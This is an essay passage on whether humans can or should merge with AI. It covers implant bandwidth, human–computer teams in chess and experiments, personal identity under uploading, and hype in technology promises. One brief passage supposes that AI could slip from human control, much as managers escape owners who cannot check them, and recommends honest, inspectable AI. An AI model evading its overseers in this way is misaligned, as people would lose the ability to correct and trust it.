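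Jiang's other point is harder to answer. Software may be able to decode a word from someone's brain activity whether the person wants to say it, is reading it, or is trying not to say it. An implant that sent out everything it could decode would be fast, but much of its output would be things the person did not mean to communicate. If users had to approve the output, the implant could send it only as fast as they approved it. Predictive software could reduce the number of approvals, much as autocomplete saves keystrokes, but the more it filled in, the less of the message the user would have chosen.

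However, a person with a low bit rate can be important as long as they still know or decide something that improves the result. A judge who chooses between "guilty" and "not guilty" conveys at most one bit, and a chief executive directs thousands of employees by talking and writing at ordinary speed.

### What happened to human–computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult computers. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed most of his advantage in calculation.

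In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to beat grandmasters who also had machines in a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in which position. Kasparov concluded that weak players with computers and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with computers and a worse method. For years people cited this result as evidence that humans and AI would always do best together.

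The advantage of human–computer teams over programs alone shrank as chess programs improved. Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. In 2017 a program without a human partner won a major freestyle event. The best programs now have ratings roughly 750 points above those of the best human players, though the two scales are only loosely comparable. Taken at face value, that gap implies that the human would score about one point in 76 games. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, most top games end in draws, so any human contribution is hard to detect.

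The more accurate an AI becomes, the harder it is for a less accurate person to improve on its answers. Suppose an AI gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI is right in about 79% of those disagreements. To beat the AI's score, the person must pick the right side more often than that. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the threshold rises to nearly 98%. A faster link would let the two compare answers sooner, but the person would still have to judge when to overrule the AI.

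### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern well beyond chess. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination did better than people working without AI, but AI alone would often have done better still.

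The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their performance. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding people usually made its performance worse. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. Musk's argument is about a future in which AI is better than people at nearly everything, which is the case where teams usually did worse than the AI alone.

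Teams did better at creating something than at making a decision, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Most of the experiments also used AI far weaker than today's. Stronger AI can give people better help, but it also makes them the weaker partner in more tasks.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) challenges the pessimistic reading. Its reanalysis of the same research found that few experiments had told participants after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, people could hardly learn when to trust the AI. Teams tended to do better in experiments that gave feedback, and when the AI also explained its answers, they tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. This is a good reason not to assume that the 2024 average will always hold. But feedback can help only while the AI still makes mistakes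 that the person can learn to catch.

The same article notes that people and AI reliably do better than either alone when they answer separately and a formula combines their answers. Their independent errors partly cancel out. This method requires no conversation or brain-computer link between them.

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved, and in February 2026 METR reported signs of a speed-up in a later round. However, it considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. Both rounds compared programmers working with and without AI, so neither measured what the programmers added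 to the AI.

These experiments suggest that poor judgement about when to rely on AI is a major problem, and a faster link would not by itself correct it. Everyone in the experiments used screens and keyboards, so a defender of implants could argue that a direct link would make for a closer partnership, but nobody has tested this.

Chess also differs from most work because its rules fix the goal. In most work, somebody has to decide what the AI should try to do, and people could keep that role without matching its speed, much as shareholders own companies whose engineering they don't understand. Musk's choice between merging with AI and becoming its pet leaves out this possibility. Owners who cannot check what their managers are doing may lose control of the company, and people may lose control of AI in the same way. But preventing that mainly requires making AI honest and open to inspection,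 and a brain implant would help only indirectly, if at all.

### Why Bostrom doubts implants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered brain–computer interfaces an unlikely route to superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move out of place. Patients with serious illnesses may accept these risks, but healthy people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. Bostrom pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that much of the brain specialises in interpreting them.

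Faster input would do little for thought, he argued, unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up almost the whole brain. They would then be building an artificial replacement for the brain, that is, an artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one would not need to put it inside a skull, and a machine outside the body is much easier to upgrade. To keep pace with AI, people would need to replace or improve their implants as often as rival machines were upgraded.

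Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge as computers do. Computers share standard file formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a pattern copied from one brain would mean little to another. Jiang makes a similar point about physical skills. Brain activity copied from a concert pianist would fit that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, and a beginner would still have to learn how to use it.

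Bostrom did see one hopeful possibility for implants. A brain permanently connected to an outside device might learn over time which signals to send and how to interpret the replies, so nobody would have to work out the brain's code in advance.

### Adding to the thinker

The best answer to the bandwidth objection is that if thinking is the bottleneck, engineers could add more capacity for thought. Musk suggested something like this in 2016, when he proposed an "AI layer" on top of the brain's emotional centres and cortex, according to Digital Trends. Kurzweil's virtual neurons would have the same purpose. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second would then apply only to people without such an addition. Meister remarked that the gap between thought and the senses would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

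This version of the merger would need a fast link because the old and new parts of the mind would have to work together closely. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, so those fibres could carry around two billion bits per second. A whole person can express only about 10 bits per second, but that limit is not a good argument against this kind of merger, because two parts of one mind may need to exchange far more.

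This is a good reply to the claim that high bandwidth is useless. It does not show that anyone can build the extra layer, and the argument for merging now depends on the claim that the enlarged thinker would still be the person who wanted to keep up. Suppose the artificial part produces conclusions at 10,000 bits per second and the biological part can examine 10. If the biological part has to approve everything, the old limit returns. If it examines only one bit in every thousand, the artificial part makes nearly all the decisions, and the human brain contributes as little as a player advising a chess program that no longer needs human help.

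A supporter can reply that the artificial layer is also part of the person, so its decisions are the person's own. We don't normally say that someone has lost control because one region of their brain did most of the processing. But this reply assumes that the layer has become part of the person, which is a claim about identity that a faster link cannot prove.

Even if a brain link let people keep pace with AI, control would remain a problem. CNNMoney's report on Musk's plans warned that hackers could turn people with implants into unwitting agents, and that users might be unable to tell their own thoughts from downloaded ones. Users would have to trust the device's maker to supply good information. The maker of an artificial layer of cortex might also be able to change what a customer believes by sending a software update.

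## Would the merged being still be the same person?

A person who received a brain implant would remain the same person on almost any theory of what a person is. It is much less certain that a person would survive uploading. On some theories the patient wakes up in a computer, and on others the patient dies and a copy wakes up. Gradual replacement of brain tissue is the hardest case, because people who agree on every fact about the operation can still disagree about whether the patient is the same person afterwards.

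The philosopher Ralph Weir (2024) writes in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that people usually want to become posthuman in order to put off death and live much better lives. That reason supports a merger only if the same person survives it. If the procedure kills the patient and produces a cleverer being with the patient's memories, that being has replaced the patient, which is what a merger was supposed to prevent.

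### One operation, two versions

In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 essay on the singularity, Chalmers (2014) imagines a patient called Dave. Tiny machines replace Dave's neurons one at a time with perfect substitutes, so his behaviour never changes. After the last neuron is replaced, he still recognises his friends and tells them he feels fine. Most people would probably say that Dave has survived the operation.

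Now suppose the machines learn what each neuron does but leave it in place, and engineers build all the substitutes inside a computer. When they switch it on, there are two candidates for being Dave. BioDave gets off the operating table with the original brain. DigiDave, in the computer, remembers lying down on the same table. It seems natural that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his friends, while DigiDave is a copy. Yet DigiDave could be the same system, part for part, as the one the gradual operation produced.

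Chalmers turns these two reactions into arguments with opposite conclusions. The pessimist argues that if DigiDave, the copy, is not Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave can hardly turn DigiDave into Dave. On this view, a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient, however good the upload is.

The optimist imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single month's change seems large enough to kill him. If Dave is the same person from each month to the next, he is the same person at the end, since if a = b and b = c, then a = c. The surgeons could then do the work in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see at what speed they would start killing him. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which the pessimist considers fatal.

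The two arguments cannot both be sound. The optimist's argument has a familiar weakness, because small changes can add up to a large one, as when someone loses one hair at a time and ends up bald. The pessimist can also say that the intermediate stages matter, because each new part joins a functioning brain and helps to carry on its activity, whereas an instant replacement has no such stages.

Even gradual replacement can produce two candidates for the original person. In the 17th century Thomas Hobbes imagined someone saving the old planks of a ship as carpenters replaced them, then putting them back together. If surgeons saved Dave's neurons and reassembled them, the man with the new brain and the man with the old one could both claim to be Dave.

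### Would the result be conscious?

Whether the upload is Dave and whether it is conscious are separate questions. Your identical twin is conscious but isn't you, and you are still yourself while unconscious under a general anaesthetic. But an upload that felt nothing would be no use to Dave, even if it counted as him.

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot by itself produce a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook. People outside would think they were talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man would only be matching shapes. Searle believed that brains cause consciousness through their biology, and that a simulated brain would no more think than a simulated storm would make anyone wet. If he is right, uploaded software would have no experiences. Chips in the skull might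 support consciousness, since he allowed that a machine with the same causal powers as neurons could be conscious, but passing on the right signals would not guarantee that they did.

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. On this view, an upload that preserved this organisation would be conscious. Chalmers, who thinks functionalists are closer to the truth, points out that a simulated storm isn't wet but a simulated computer really is a computer. To decide which of these consciousness resembles, he asks what would happen to Dave's experience during the gradual operation. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich inner life and none. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see only in grey, say, while sincerely insisting that he saw colours. Chalmers finds both very hard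 to believe and concludes that the experience would stay. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) treats this kind of argument as a common challenge to theories on which consciousness is not purely physical.

Searle had suggested another possible outcome of the same operation in 1992. The patient might realise he was going blind and try to cry out, only to hear his own voice calmly report that he could see a red object. This requires the patient to have a thought that nothing in his brain corresponds to, since the chips are sending exactly the signals that healthy neurons would. Chalmers's argument is more convincing, though it assumes that perfect substitutes are possible. It also doesn't explain how chips would produce experience, but he replies that nobody can explain how neurons do it either.

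The current dispute about whether chatbots are conscious does not settle whether an uploaded brain would be. Fortune quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who expects many researchers to consider AI systems serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. It also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who flatly denies that they are conscious. A functionalist could agree with Suleyman about chatbots and still expect an uploaded brain to be conscious, because a chatbot isn't organised like a brain.

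### Is a person a pattern?

Kurzweil thinks a conscious upload could also be the same person because he holds a view called patternism. Kurzweil (2002), in *How Can We Possibly Tell If It’s Conscious?*, observed that the body constantly replaces its molecules, so that what lasts is the way they are organised. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. If a person is a pattern of this kind, recreating the pattern in another material should move the person there.

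Kurzweil exaggerated when he wrote that he was made of completely different particles from a month earlier. Carbon dating shows that the DNA in most neurons of the cortex is about as old as the person. But the body replaces much of its matter, so survival can hardly require keeping all of it.

He also saw the problem with his own view. If engineers copied him in his sleep and announced the next morning that they no longer needed his old body, he would object. The copy would not be him, so destroying the original would be "the end of me". Gradual replacement produces the same result, so it seemed to be the end of him too. And since his body was already replacing itself, he seemed to be ending all the time. The 2002 essay leaves this puzzle unsolved. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he retells it with a "You" who changes bit by bit and a "You 2" made from a scan, and again finds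 the two equivalent.

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, challenges the idea that recreating the pattern of someone's brain is enough to bring that person back. Imagine that two societies own a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question him about his work but spare him further suffering, so it decides to make a replica. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself, to attract tourists. Both would load the same data into the same kind of computer. If that is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, the British society cannot make a mere replica.

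A patternist could accept this and say that Wittgenstein would be in both places, much as *Moby-Dick* is one book in many copies. Olson replies that a pattern in this sense never changes, whereas people fall asleep and wake up. Any change happens to a particular copy, and a scan leaves the particular copy behind. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, make a similar objection to treating the mind as a program. A program is abstract, like an equation, but minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A defender could correctly answer that a program running on a computer also does both, but two computers running the same program are two particular things, so the defender still has to say which of them, if either, is Dave.

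Many philosophers who base identity on psychology therefore add a condition. A future person is you if their mental life continues yours in the right way and nobody else's does. This rules out two Daves, but Olson points out that a harmless brain scan would then be fatal as soon as someone used the data to create a second person. Someone could do this without your knowledge, and you would cease to exist without anybody noticing. In another version, Dave is whichever candidate continues him most closely, so he is BioDave if BioDave is alive and DigiDave if not. Whether the conscious being in the computer is Dave then depends on what happens to somebody else.

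### What if identity is not what matters?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought these puzzles arise because we care about the wrong thing. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if one upload is as good as ordinary survival, making a second cannot make the result as bad as death. Dave cannot be identical to two different people, but each could carry on his memories, intentions and character. Parfit concluded that these connections matter, rather than identity.

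On his view, once we know exactly how much of Dave's mind and body has continued, there is nothing more to know. Weir compares asking whether the result is "really" Dave to asking whether England was the same nation after 1066. We can describe what the Norman Conquest changed and what it left alone, and then we only have to decide how to use the words "same nation".

This seems to favour uploading, because there is no hidden fact about identity that uploading could fail to preserve, but Weir thinks it leads transhumanists into a dilemma. They want to become posthuman because they care greatly about their own survival, which Parfit thought would make sense only if identity were a deep, all-or-nothing fact, like the presence of a soul. But they think they can survive the change because they assume the opposite, that identity is just a matter of continuity.

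The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued that people who learn that survival is only continuity should start to value continuity. He compared them to a man who loves cubes but does not care about solids with six square faces. When the man learns that these are the same thing, he should start to love the solids, not give up on cubes. Weir answers with the example of someone who treasures amethyst because it is supposed to prevent drunkenness. This person could sensibly value it less after learning that it is ordinary purple quartz.

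Weir's example fits people whose concern for the future depends on a belief in something like a soul. But his dilemma does not show that a merger is worse than staying as we are. If Parfit is right, waking up tomorrow morning is also just a matter of continuity. An upload with equally strong continuity would be about as good, even if both were worth less than we had thought. Weir's better point is that anyone who values these connections has a reason to keep them strong, and therefore to avoid the dramatic transformations that transhumanists advertise.

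### What Chalmers would risk

Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain in a scan. He would happily upload gradually if the alternative were to carry on in an increasingly slow biological body. To make the strongest case for gradual uploading, he imagines that Dave stays awake throughout. If replacing a few neurons never interrupts Dave's consciousness, a single stream of experience runs from the first replacement to the last, which Chalmers takes as very strong evidence that Dave remains the same person.

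He also predicts that most people will stop worrying once their friends have had the operation and seem unchanged. He may be right about what people will believe, but their friends' reports would not be evidence that the friends had survived. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey on preserving people for possible revival, said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. It would do this whether the original person had survived or died.

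Philosophers are divided. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a perfect duplicate from new matter. In the table, "further fact" means the view that identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity.

| Theory of identity | Philosophers who accept or lean towards it | Of these, teletransporter is survival | Of these, it is death |
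|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Overall, 38% chose survival and 31% chose death. In a 2020 follow-up that asked directly about uploading, just over half chose death, about twice as many as chose survival.

### Are we living animals?

Olson thinks uploading has a deeper problem than the possibility of copies. In *To be human is to be animal*, he defends the view that each of us is a biological organism. You cannot send an organism as data, just as you cannot ship bricks to Australia by scanning them and emailing the file, so the animal stays behind however the scan is done.

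Olson's main argument is that a human animal has a working brain and can presumably think. If you were something other than that animal, two beings would be thinking your thoughts, and you could never know which of them was you. The usual objection is that if surgeons put your brain into Olson's skull, the person who woke up would remember your life, and most people feel that it would be you. On Olson's view, you would stay behind without a brain, and he would have a new one. He accepts this consequence, but it explains why his view is unpopular.

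The view also rules out gradual replacement. A bullet lodged in a man's shoulder is inside him but not part of him, because it isn't involved in the growth and metabolism that keep him alive. Olson thinks the same is true of an artificial hip or a brain chip. As surgeons replaced Dave's neurons, the animal would get smaller and acquire more gadgets, and eventually it would die. Kurzweil's body also replaces its molecules, but it builds the new ones into living tissue.

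On this theory an implant is safe, but the user never merges with it. That undermines the idea that an artificial layer's decisions would be the user's own because the layer is part of the user. But in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us to a computer, which brings the argument back to Parfit.

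### Could an enhancement end the customer's life?

The philosopher Susan Schneider shares many of the hopes of transhumanism, but she thinks an enhancement could kill the person who bought it without anyone noticing. She and Turner imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she gives two reasons for caution. If chips cannot support consciousness, replacing the relevant parts of the brain would end the customer's life as a conscious being. Even if they can, too many changes might replace the customer with a different person.

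Schneider takes an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with an inoperable brain condition pays for an android copy of himself. He expects to wake up cured, but he climbs out of the scanner as ill as before, while the android goes off to enjoy his life. Schneider suggests that patternism should also require a person to follow a continuous path through space and time, which the man does and the android doesn't. But with this condition, patternism no longer supports uploading by scan, which is the main thing transhumanists wanted it for.

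Her worry about too many changes applies even to someone who keeps a biological brain. Suppose that Merge came as 60 monthly upgrades and each preserved 98% of the customer's existing memories and traits. After five years, about 30% of the original ones (0.98⁶⁰) would remain. Whether the customer has survived depends on which of two relations we count. Parfit distinguished direct connections, such as remembering a particular day, from an overlapping chain of them. The chain would be unbroken, because each month's person closely resembles the previous month's, but the direct connections between the first month and the final one would be weak.

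Growing up also weakens these connections, but nobody thinks that a girl dies by becoming a woman of 60. Slow enhancement is therefore easier to accept than Schneider's warning suggests, though ordinary growth takes decades and leaves the same living brain in place. Schneider would choose gradual biological enhancements for that reason, and she is convinced that uploading would only create a double. But she told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that if she had a month to live she might try some brain chips and hope for the best. That is sensible under uncertainty, since a dying person has much less to lose.

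### Does a mind need its own body?

All these cases treat the brain as the part that matters. The theologian Victoria Lorrimar objected in 2019 that this makes the body sound like packaging. She drew on research into metaphor, which suggests that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience. For example, we speak of warm friendships and rising prices because we have felt the warmth of another body and watched piles of things get taller. A mind that moved into a computer without a body might gradually stop understanding ideas like these, even if the scan had copied every memory.

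Engineers could give the upload a simulated body, but it isn't clear how good the simulation would have to be. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* asks whether a generic body would be enough or an emulation would need the original's physique and biochemistry. It also gives the opposing view, that lasting memories and personality are in the brain while the rest of the body mostly affects passing states such as moods. People lose limbs and have organs and parts of the ear replaced without becoming different people.

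Noland Arbaugh and T15 are good evidence for this reply, because each remained himself after losing most of his control over his body. But both still have a heartbeat, hormones and a stomach, so their cases do not show what would happen to a mind that lost all of these. Lorrimar's objection is therefore a serious problem for uploading into a bare computer, a smaller one for an upload with a detailed body, and hardly a problem for implants.

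### Have people always merged with their tools?

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks people already merge with the tools they use. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), he and Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so the address was among his beliefs before he looked it up. Their conditions were that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote the entry because he accepted it at the time.

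Clark extended the idea in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), arguing that human brains are unusually good at making tools part of their thinking. On his account, people have been merging with technology since they first had language and writing, and an electronic implant would continue that process. Critics reply that regular use does not make a tool part of the mind, because a tool such as Otto's notebook can help him think without doing any thinking itself.

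If Clark is right, some mergers are clearly coherent. Otto keeps his brain and body, nobody copies him, and he is the same man before and after he buys the notebook. Turner and Schneider think outside records such as lifelogs, which store details of someone's daily life, could even strengthen the psychological continuity on which some theories base identity.

But this keeps the word "merger" by giving up most of what made the idea exciting. If people merged with their tools thousands of years ago, nobody needs to predict that they will do it by 2045. Merging with tools also did not let people survive death. When Otto dies, his family will not think that part of him is still alive in his notebook.

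Kurzweil's plan is more ambitious because he expects the outside part to grow until the biological part hardly matters. Someone with 99.9% of their mind's capacity in the cloud could still lose much more than 0.1% of themselves when their brain died, because capacity does not measure how much of a person is there. A lawyer's files contain far more words than the lawyer can remember, but they do not carry on the lawyer's life. The cloud part could do so only if it had the person's memories and character, and an experience of its own. It would then be an upload, which raises the same question as Dave's case.

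### Which mergers make sense?

The table is based on the assumption that the resulting mind is conscious. If it isn't, the person does not survive uploading in any row, and survives gradual replacement only until it removes whatever the brain needs for experience.

| What a person is | Implant added to a living brain | Gradual replacement | Upload from a scan that destroys the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
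| A pattern | Survives if the changes preserve enough of the pattern | Survives | Survives, and so does every other copy |
| A continuing mental life with no rival | Survives if the changes are gradual | Survives | Survives if there is only one upload |
| Nothing beyond connections that come in degrees (Parfit) | Keeps most of what matters | Keeps most of what matters | Keeps most of what matters, even with two uploads |
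| A living animal (Olson) | Survives, but the implant is not part of the person | Dies | Dies |
| A particular brain | Survives while enough of the brain works | Dies at some point | Dies |
| A soul or other further fact | Probably survives | Nobody could tell | Nobody could tell |

Gradual replacement has a better claim to preserve the person than a scan does, because it leaves only one candidate for being the original person and keeps the stream of experience unbroken. But that claim still depends on rejecting the idea that we are animals or brains. An implant is the only kind of merger that a cautious person could accept without first choosing a theory of personal identity, provided that it changes the person slowly. It cannot make anyone immortal, however, because the person still depends on a brain that ages.

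## Who gains from the promise, and does that make it hype?

Founders and early investors gain most from the promise of a singularity, because they can raise money on it long before anyone knows whether it will come true. This helps explain why the promise of a merger has survived so many missed dates. But people can also profit from a true forecast, and in 2026 many of the people building AI asked governments for ways to slow it down.

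Several proponents have conflicts of interest. Musk says people need implants to keep up with AI, and his company makes implants. Altman has been predicting a human–machine merger since 2017 and co-founded Merge Labs to pursue one. Kurzweil advises Subsense. Their critics can gain too, by selling books and winning grants, but the sums are far smaller.

### How a promise survives a missed date

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts affect technology. One of its founding works, *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), argued that promises turn into requirements.

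Suppose researchers promise an implant that lets people type by thought. A funding agency likes the idea and sets a target of 40 words a minute within five years. The researchers now have to meet the target, and rival countries start their own programmes to keep up. Laboratories hire staff, and students choose their careers accordingly. When the five years are up, many people depend on the work continuing. If the implant manages only 20 words a minute, they are more likely to revise the target than to give up, and the process repeats with the new target.

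Expectations can also help to bring about what they predict. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes them as guiding research, attracting investment and giving people roles. Chip-makers, for example, used Moore's law as a roadmap for planning their products, so the forecast helped to produce the trend. It is harder to see how expectations could make brain tissue tolerate electrodes.

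*Democracy versus innovation* (2019) lists the usual explanations promoters give when a technology fails: too little money, too much legislation, or a society that wasn't ready. Any of these may be true in a particular case, but promoters can offer them whatever went wrong, and the first two imply that promoters should get more money and fewer rules next time.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" to describe promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them. Ordinary hype persuades investors that an opportunity is about to close, and it fades when results disappoint. Deep hype can hold their interest for much longer. Its vagueness also makes failure easier to survive. A company that promised insulin would have trouble recovering if its insulin didn't work, whereas a company that promises to transform civilisation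 can change its product and keep the promise.

This fits the merger better than it fits AI. Belsunces Gonçalves applied it to AGI in August 2025, but a little over a year later AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Those proofs are interim results that outsiders can check, though they are not AGI. Nobody has produced comparable results for artificial layers of neocortex.

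Investors needn't believe a promise to fund it. Suppose a venture capital fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups, and each has a 5% chance of returning $50 million and otherwise returns nothing. On average, one will succeed and the fund will turn $20 million into $50 million, even though any given start-up will almost certainly fail. The $252 million invested in Merge Labs therefore suggests that its investors think the potential return is large, but not necessarily that they think success is likely.

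### The promise of pig organs

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, traced a full cycle in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. The idea had fallen into disrepute until genetic engineering revived it. Researchers hoped that adding human genes to pigs would stop patients' immune systems from rejecting the organs. In the early 1990s a leading British company expected to begin trials in patients in 1996. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everybody would have a pig heart fitted at 50.

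Drug companies saw a huge market, since transplant patients need drugs to suppress their immune systems. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for progress. A government regulator recalled that the official committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone was thinking of whole organs, not brain cells. Researchers had expected few difficulties once they overcame the first immune reaction, which can destroy a foreign organ within hours, but they then found further immune barriers.

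By 2003 much of the hope had moved to stem cells. Brown and Michael asked people who had lived through the first disappointment whether stem cells would disappoint too. A kidney surgeon thought they wouldn't, because using human cells doesn't go against basic biology the way putting a pig's kidney into a person does. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the same "brick walls" and blamed the pressure to exaggerate when raising money.

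Brown and Michael use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" to explain this disagreement. Researchers are uncertain because they see what goes wrong in the laboratory. Outsiders who back a rival technology or object on moral grounds are uncertain too. The most confident people are in between, using the results without producing them. The same scientist can be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors. Founders profit as soon as the share price rises, while investors, patients and policymakers usually lose out if the promise fails years later.

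In January 2022, surgeons in Baltimore transplanted a gene-edited pig's heart into a dying man, who lived for two more months. Another American received a pig kidney in January 2025 that worked for 271 days, and companies have begun formal trials. The people who promoted pig-organ transplants in the 1990s were about 25 years too early, but they were right that a pig's organ could keep a person alive for a time. Someone who dismissed the whole idea as hype in 2003 would have given investors good advice but been wrong about what the technology could eventually do.

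### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) describes a way of talking that makes such promises more persuasive. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, which some enthusiasts expected to make people immortal. A speaker asks who should have access to such a technology if it ever arrives. The discussion then moves on to access, and everyone forgets the "if". A more aggressive version turns the mere possibility into a duty to fund the research. Someone argues that if science could end ageing, withholding the cure would be like murder, so anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice.

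Nordmann thought this wasted ethical attention, which he considered scarce. People were debating immortality when they could have been looking at technologies already on their way. For example, the toxicity of tiny manufactured particles was a real problem that people took some time to discuss properly.

One of his examples concerns brain–computer interfaces. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006, and at "a similar rate of progress" users might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020.

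Two measurements cannot support such a date, because they can be extended to give very different ones. Speech carries about 780 bits a minute on Zheng and Meister's lower estimate. If the implants' rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would have reached that speed in 2010. If it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years instead, they would reach it in about 2084. T15's speech implant, one of the best so far, transmits nearly 300 bits a minute.

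Nordmann was right to distrust the forecast, but less justified in doubting that the field had even begun to make progress towards speech. He argued that a thought has a meaning and may not be an object that anyone can find inside one person's brain. Engineers avoided this problem by decoding attempts to move the mouth.

Nordmann also misjudged which futures to ignore. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" and compared Bostrom's reasoning to that of creationists who say biologists must either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as another unproven theory. Bostrom's advice now looks much more prudent.

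Nordmann's own comparison with global warming suggests a better rule. He observed that people first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real and then discussed what to do about it. AI has now passed this kind of check, but uploading has not, so a detailed debate about the voting rights of uploaded people can wait.

### The political case against the singularity

The critics with the most serious political objections think the promise does harm whether or not it comes true. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, and argued in a 2024 paper that these movements drive the race to build AGI. The first four are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI) and cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through space). The others are rationalism (here, a community Yudkowsky founded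 to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the distant future).

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper of the same name, which argues that these movements share members, historical roots and an expectation that technology will bring either paradise or catastrophe. Gebru and Torres also accuse the movements of discriminatory attitudes, including an obsession with IQ. The movements have influence because billionaires sympathetic to them have provided tens of billions of dollars.

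The historical roots lie in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to alter people within one generation. Supporters of this second wave reject the prejudices of the first, but Gebru and Torres doubt that these supporters have escaped them, and quote offensive statements by leading figures as evidence.

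A choice can also be less free than it looks. A 2020 essay in Current Affairs highlights a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which he imagines that elites might adopt biological enhancement first, and that reluctant parents might then follow so that their children would not be at a disadvantage. These parents would be under pressure even though no law forced them. Employers who preferred staff with brain implants would put adults under the same pressure. Bostrom has suggested that a society could reduce such inequalities by redistributing wealth or paying for everyone's enhancements, but people would still be under pressure to accept them even if cost were no longer a problem.

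Gebru and Torres also object on practical grounds that nobody can write adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do any task. They want researchers to build systems with a definite purpose, which engineers can test. They argue that companies that talk about future catastrophes can present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do.

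Fear of catastrophe may even speed up the race to build superhuman AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that this fear has made believers more determined to develop it first. OpenAI's history supports this argument. Musk and Altman helped to found the company in 2015 partly because they feared what others might build, and its products later drew in many more competitors.

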